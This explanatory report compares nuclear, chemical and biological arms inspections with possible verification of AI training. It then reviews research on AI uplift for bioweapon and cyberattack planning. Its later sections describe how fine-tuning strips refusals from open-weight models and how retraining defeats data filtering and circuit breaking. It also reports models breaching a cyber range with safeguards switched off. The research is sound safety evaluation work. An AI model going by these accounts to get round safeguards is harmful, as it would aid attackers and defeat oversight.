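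### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of this applies only to sites that a state has declared. Baker explains that the negotiators who designed the system around 1970 mostly left the job of finding secret plants to national intelligence agencies. The negotiators thought that few countries could build a complete set of secret plants, and that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

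After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear bomb, and that some of the work had taken place in buildings next to ones they regularly visited. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, later compared what Iraq meant for nuclear safeguards to what Chernobyl meant for nuclear safety.

The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for states. States that accept it must also report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces with a cloth almost anywhere else in the country, because enrichment scatters tiny particles that a laboratory can identify. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had a Protocol in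 force. The agency was confident that 75 of those 137 had no secret nuclear material, and was still evaluating most of the rest.

Even with the Protocol, the agency can't search a whole country. Baker finds that it mostly learns where to look from national intelligence services, which use satellites, spies and perhaps intercepted messages. This complicates the claim that arms control works without mass surveillance, because some of those services also collect ordinary people's communications in bulk. But their tips concern particular plants and shipments, and none of the known cases required a record of what the whole population was doing.

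### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

The first task of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was to watch governments destroy their chemical weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The OPCW counted 3,518 chemical weapons inspections up to August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Members had also destroyed 74 weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful uses.

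Making sure that no one starts again is harder, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and ink. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, from those with hardly any peaceful use to those that industry uses in bulk. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it. In Britain one government office handles the declarations, inspections and licences, as described in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Several thousand industrial sites are open to inspection, but the OPCW planned only 200 industry inspections in 2025, down from the previously normal 241 a year.

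Inspectors in a chemical plant could learn trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access. The inspectors arrive with a set question, such as whether the plant has made an ingredient of nerve gas. Staff may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computers and limit the chemical analysis to listed substances. They may also limit inspectors to a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. But if staff block one way of answering the question, they must make every reasonable effort to provide another.

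American and Russian inspectors used the same principle to count nuclear warheads. Baker describes how the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning anything about their design.

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' warning and cannot refuse, but it can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is plenty of time to move documents, though chemical traces are harder to remove. No government has publicly asked for a challenge inspection. That might mean the threat of one deters cheating, or that governments are afraid of finding nothing and then facing a demand to be inspected themselves.

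Chemical weapons inspectors have done well at confirming that declared weapons were destroyed, but much less well at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors were still looking for undeclared sites in 2025, after the government fell, and found at least two that may qualify, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

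Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017, and a few months later Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reports that Dutch intelligence has confirmed Russian use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers. The OPCW's staff can't investigate such an allegation unless a member state asks them to, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

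### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

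The Soviet government would not have let inspectors in, and the same secrecy was partly behind its cheating, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspectors. Biology is also harder to inspect. After the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept some of the most intrusive inspections any country has faced, and it still hid its biological weapons programme for four years, passing off its main production site as an animal feed factory. Inspectors became suspicious when they learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the medium used for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq confessed in 1995.

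During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention drafted a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and American biodefence work. Both complaints had some basis. A fermenter looks much the same whether it contains a vaccine or a weapon, and a government can destroy a bacterial culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a single vial.

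### Nine nuclear powers and several near misses

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Baker finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also finds no case of a government trying to take a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. The main failures happened at places inspectors did not know about, or after a government had shut inspectors out.

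North Korea is the worst of these cases. It joined the treaty in 1985, and when inspectors arrived in 1992 they found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze its main plants but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty, and in 2006 tested its first bomb. Inspectors had caught the original lie, but they couldn't stop a government willing to put up with isolation and poverty.

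Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around inspections in a different way. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many of his suppliers were ordinary engineering firms that handled no nuclear material, so safeguards didn't cover them. Intelligence agencies broke up Khan's network after intercepting a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Investigators later found that the network had kept bomb designs as computer files, and nobody can be sure who still has copies. But Libya, which had bought a design, had no bomb because it lacked enriched uranium.

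In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites in Iran had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Nonpro Archive (2025). Iran accepted much tighter monitoring under a 2015 deal, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the deal's main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway. Iran then started to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

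On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

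The agency has also been unable to check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should normally verify every month. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This fits Grossi's warning, repeated in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from the stock if it chose to.

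A second war began in February 2026 and ended with an interim accord in June. Grossi said the accord gave his inspectors access, while an Iranian minister said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By late November Iran was refusing inspections until the agency condemned the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the agency has noticed regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium. Iran is breaking its safeguards agreement by keeping inspectors out. But the bombing made matters worse, because the agency could account for this uranium before the attacks and can't now.

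### How much credit inspections deserve

There are nine nuclear powers, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but inspections are only one possible reason. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes in the 1970s. Bombs are also expensive, and most governments have never tried to get one. Baker cites a count of only seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. Few governments are known to have built biological weapons since 1975, even though no inspectors were checking, so governments have other reasons for restraint.

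The Additional Protocol's record is also limited evidence that it works. Baker counts no known major failures, but he knows of only one country, Iran, that may have pursued a weapon with the Protocol in operation. A system that caught only half of all cheats would have an even chance of the same record. Governments that want a bomb are also less likely to join the Protocol.

Still, inspections have almost certainly helped. A government that can't use its declared plants to make a bomb has to build secret ones, which takes longer, costs more and gives foreign intelligence agencies more chances to notice. Inspectors can also reassure a country's neighbours that it isn't building a bomb, so they feel less need for one themselves. Without inspections there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers, though nobody can say how many more.

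### What inspections cost

Inspectors watch governments, factories and materials, and have little to do with people who work elsewhere. They also work under tight restrictions. Hosts escort them and check their equipment, and many of their cameras record without sending live pictures abroad. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, by Baker's figures. Bostrom's panopticon would cost about 7,000 times as much each year, even by his optimistic estimate.

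One drawback of nuclear inspections is unfairness. The five official nuclear powers let the IAEA into selected civilian sites under voluntary agreements, while other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular sites and materials. Governments have put up with this for half a century, but any country that resents inspections can complain of unequal treatment.

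Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American officials admitted that they had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iran has similar worries, and recently complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

The worst consequence has been war. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot stop one, and the Security Council often can't agree on what to do. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and what was very likely another in Syria in 2007, and the agency is still trying to establish what Syria was doing. *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on the next steps in August. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. More than 100,000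 people died in the war that followed. Suleyman worries that controlling AI would take away people's privacy, but this history suggests that he should worry at least as much about how governments would enforce the rules on one another.

### The case for treating AI like nuclear technology

Baker argues that some of this experience carries over to AI. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, whose leaders called in 2023 for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, but his claim is quite narrow. He considers only rules on training AI models with thousands of specialized chips, and argues that the main obstacles to checking compliance are secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent.

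He thinks nuclear inspectors have overcome obstacles at least as bad. Nearly every country tells the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so governments might also agree to disclose the locations of their data centres. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections, provided developers could not switch to consumer chips. It also helps that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium comes from many places. His optimism depends on engineers finding a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without revealing companies' secrets.

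Baker also observes that every strong system of nuclear inspection grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA could fix some weaknesses quickly because its existing agreements gave it powers it had not used. Changes that each country had to ratify, like the Additional Protocol, took years longer, and some countries still haven't accepted them. He therefore recommends starting with a modest system for AI that inspectors can expand later, even if it leaves big gaps at first.

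### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Fissile material has several properties that make inspection easier, and the things that go into AI share only some of them:

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people get more | Large, expensive plants | A few very advanced factories | Copying a file | Teaching, publishing or rediscovery |
| Signs an inspector could look for | Radiation and stray particles | Large buildings and heavy power use | Almost none | Almost none |
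| Amount needed for harm | Fixed by physics | Shrinks as training methods improve | One copy | A few skilled people |
| Chance of getting it back after it spreads | Good, if someone finds it | Good, if someone finds them | Practically none | None |

A given amount of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it was in 1970, so the IAEA can keep the same thresholds for decades. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard keeps shrinking, which is the problem Toner described with her imaginary uranium. Kembery cites an estimate that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, the amount of Toner's uranium needed would fall from 25 kilograms to less than 200 grams in five years. The estimate is uncertain, and Kembery accepts that progress might hit a ceiling, but even at the slow end of the range the amount would fall about 25-fold over those five years.

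Baker admits that AI leaves nothing like the particles that reveal a secret enrichment plant. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model. Inspectors have a good chance of catching a large training run, which can last for months, but monthly visits would not stop a thief or a careless employee from copying finished weights, which could take only hours.

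The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the countries most in need of AI inspection are the leaders, the United States and China. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer and somewhat encouraging comparison. In 1972 the Soviets rejected inspectors as spies, so the two sides had to rely largely on satellites. Under a treaty signed in 1987, each country let the other station about 30 monitors beside one of its missile plants. This trust didn't last. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

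Nuclear inspection is therefore a reasonable model for checking frontier AI training, as long as that training takes huge numbers of chips. The chemical convention may be a better guide to what inspectors should do inside an AI company, because it covers private businesses whose products are mostly harmless and protects their secrets through managed access. Leaked weights are most like biological agents, because anyone with a sample can grow more, and arms inspectors have never found a good way to deal with that.

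None of these systems was designed to catch small groups like the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money. No inspectors hindered the cult, and its attacks killed as few people as they did largely because its members made mistakes. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo but harmed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but the sarin was impure and the cult released it by poking plastic bags with umbrellas. Purer sarin, spread more effectively, could have killed far more.

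## Experiments on AI misuse and on model safeguards

The fear about open proliferation is that an AI model would have helped a group like Aum Shinrikyo avoid its mistakes. Open weights would make such attacks much more likely only if AI helps people significantly more than a search engine does and if model safeguards fail once anyone can download the model. Researchers have tested both conditions. The results on safeguards are fairly clear, but the results on how much AI helps depend a lot on whether people are working in a laboratory or on a computer.

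### Trials of attack planning

In an uplift trial, researchers usually split volunteers at random into two groups, give one group internet access and the other internet access plus an AI model, and set both the same task. Ideally, experts then mark the work without knowing who had the model.

The first trials, published in early 2024, found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, had 15 small teams plan an attack with or without a model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report no significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out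 of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

Anthropic got a more worrying result in 2025, when people who used its Claude Opus 4 model to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. However, company trials like this one had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

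Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so people might gain more as they learn to use AI well. One weakness is that just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems.

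Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger trial with an unreleased model. Their 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 139 in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, and they had to imagine a lone attacker with $7,500. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists rated each stage of the plans without knowing which plans involved AI.

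Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a rating rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did when Amazon repeated the test with added safeguards. The biology result is somewhat reassuring, but the standard is demanding enough that a smaller real effect could have fallen short of it.

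### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work, as opposed to written plans, comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to choose. Together, the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus involved was harmless.

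Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

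The participants' experiences suggest why the effect was so small. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

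The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is consistent with modest uplift, but it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into capable virologists.

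*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It suggests that people with some university training in biology might gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial weakly supports this, since the biologists gained more than the students. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience mattered in growing cells, but hardly any of their participants had much experience. If the review is right, trials with novices could miss the most dangerous users, such as groups that, like Aum Shinrikyo, include trained scientists.

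### What the biology trials leave out

None of the volunteers wanted to hurt anyone. A trial can show what people are able to do with a model, but not how many would try to cause harm. In Bostrom's argument, the risk depends heavily on that number. It is also hard to say whether real attackers would do better or worse than volunteers. They might persist for years instead of eight weeks, but they would have to work in secret and without a well-stocked laboratory.

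An attack also has many stages, and no trial has covered them all in practice. Hong and colleagues' participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Participants in the planning trials considered more stages but did not carry them out.

This matters because small gains can multiply. If an attack has five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, the overall chance would rise more than fivefold, to about 1.3%. If AI helped that much with only one stage, the overall chance would rise to just 0.34%. These numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent, but researchers can't distinguish these two cases from the trials so far.

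The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Mallaby thinks open Chinese models trail the American frontier by eight months. With a six-month publication delay, an open model of similar strength may be nearly ready by the time researchers publish a trial of a closed model. Even without conclusive trials, developers and government testers already treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

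### The December 2026 cyber range result

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because hacking requires no laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

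AISI then spent five months designing and building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the help of a security firm. It had stronger security and, unlike earlier ranges, no weakness planted for a model to find. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

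The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform like this. That matters less for judging open release, because anyone who downloaded an equally capable open model could remove its safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Finally, nobody was defending the network, which is probably the biggest difference from a well-run company, whose staff would have many hours to notice an intruder.

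*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, includes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. OpenAI nonetheless rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, and AISI said its results support that rating. OpenAI applies this label to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

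AISI did not measure uplift the way the biology trials did, by comparing people with and without the models. Skilled human hackers might also have broken into Zero Energy. But a person with no hacking skill could not have done it alone, and would need little more than a goal and a few hundred dollars to do it with one of these models. The case for large uplift is therefore much stronger in hacking than in biology. Both Astra models are closed, however, so the relevance of this result to the first horn of the dilemma depends partly on how soon an open model matches them.

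### Why safeguards on open models fail

An open model has only the safeguards that its developer trained into it. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can easily remove the refusals and make that knowledge available again.

Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes. Standard tests often failed to detect the change. A company that adapts an open model to answer its customers' questions could therefore make the model more dangerous without knowing it.

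Many open models also refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 open models, including the company's own new model Beam, on 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Beam refused about 65% of them and two other models did about as well or better, but the other ten each refused 36% or less. Someone with a dangerous question may not have to remove any safeguards from most of these models.

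### Filtering the training data

A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all, as Suleyman suggested in 2023. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every training document with at least two terms related to biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

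The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on tests of the dangerous topics, and no better than chance on one type of test. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of this training, which used about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps, so this was an improvement of more than tenfold.

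The attack was still fairly cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost perhaps $100 or $200 to rent, and a well-funded group could try for far longer. The models were also small. Beam has about 500 billion weights, over 70 times as many, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from its remaining knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues also measured knowledge with test questions about related but less dangerous science, which is not a direct measure of practical help with a weapon.

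A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by connecting it to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with a second method, "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of certain topics. But none of their defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could read the documents it finds without AI. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice may need a model to explain what the documents mean.

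Filtering would probably be less effective against hacking, because people use the same programming knowledge to write software and to break into it. It also can't help with open models that people have already downloaded. Still, filtering out biology text looks well worth doing, since it costs little and seems to last much longer than other safeguards. Developers have been slow to adopt filtering fully. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but put off filtering for specific harms until future models.

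### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the company's second-highest risk level.

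OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' abilities in biology.

This test is a much better way to judge an open model than checking whether the original version refuses bad requests, and OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker. But attackers can keep inventing new methods for years after a release, and OpenAI can't take the model back. The model also passed partly because it was less capable than the frontier models. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biology as a precaution, and an open model of that strength might well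 have failed.

Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection gave twenty volunteers without a science education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Beam had scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, on which a score of 31% is better than the typical expert's. Despite this, most of the volunteers with Beam evidently could not use it to make a workable plan.

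Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because nobody in it worked without AI. Ten people per group are also too few to estimate how often someone will score 56, which matters when millions of people can download the model and a single success could be a disaster.

OpenAI and Reflection both judged their models partly by comparison with open models that people could already download. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But over many releases, the risk could grow a lot even if each developer adds only a little. If each new open model were 10% more dangerous than the last, and every developer considered 10% too little to matter, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. OpenAI's comparison with its "High" level avoids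 this problem, as long as the company doesn't raise the level over time.

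## How fast AI capabilities spread and what harm has followed

A developer who compares a new open model with existing ones is measuring it against a rising standard. By most estimates, the best open-weight models of 2026 can do what the best closed models could four to seven months earlier. The harm visible so far is much smaller than the first horn of the dilemma implies, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

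### How far open models trail

Researchers estimate the gap between open and closed models by running both on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They find a closed model that did about as well as the open one and count the months between their releases. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three such estimates. Government testers have made their own, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

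| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they appear. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152 on it, close to the 153 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

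The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking problems, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that call for ten years' experience. It did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models would not keep up in every area, so any single figure for the lag is a little misleading.

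Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Public scores directly affect Z.ai's share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so the company has a good reason to care about them. Tests can also underestimate open models. Companies that host them may run them badly, and AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

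It's unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models have gained ground on its tests. Epoch AI's figure for the gap in general ability grew slightly. Either way, the adaptation buffer that Toner wants defenders to use is about half a year, a little shorter than Mallaby's guess of eight months.

### The falling cost of a given ability

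Once a capability is available, it also gets cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Answering one question on a PhD-level science test, at 75% accuracy, cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost fell 750-fold, whereas the average rate would have cut it less than 50-fold, so the speed varies a lot from task to task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold.

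These are the costs of running a model, while the six-month halving time in Kembery's thesis was for the cost of training one. Running costs matter more to someone who has downloaded a model and wants to try an attack many times. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded, and it did not get as far into the network as GLM-5.2.

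The hardware needed to run a given capability also becomes easier to get. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and conversation, and small models may be further behind at long cyberattacks. But if the finding holds for hacking, a government that monitored only data centres would lose track of each dangerous capability about a year after it first appeared.

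### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, so even at half a byte per weight the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Anyone can download a model like this, but most people would have to rent machines to run it.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding and office tasks on which Anthropic built its business. It also says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused so much alarm in January 2025. This is surely an exaggeration, but a model can attract wide attention long before it is very useful.

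Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it in controlled environments to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

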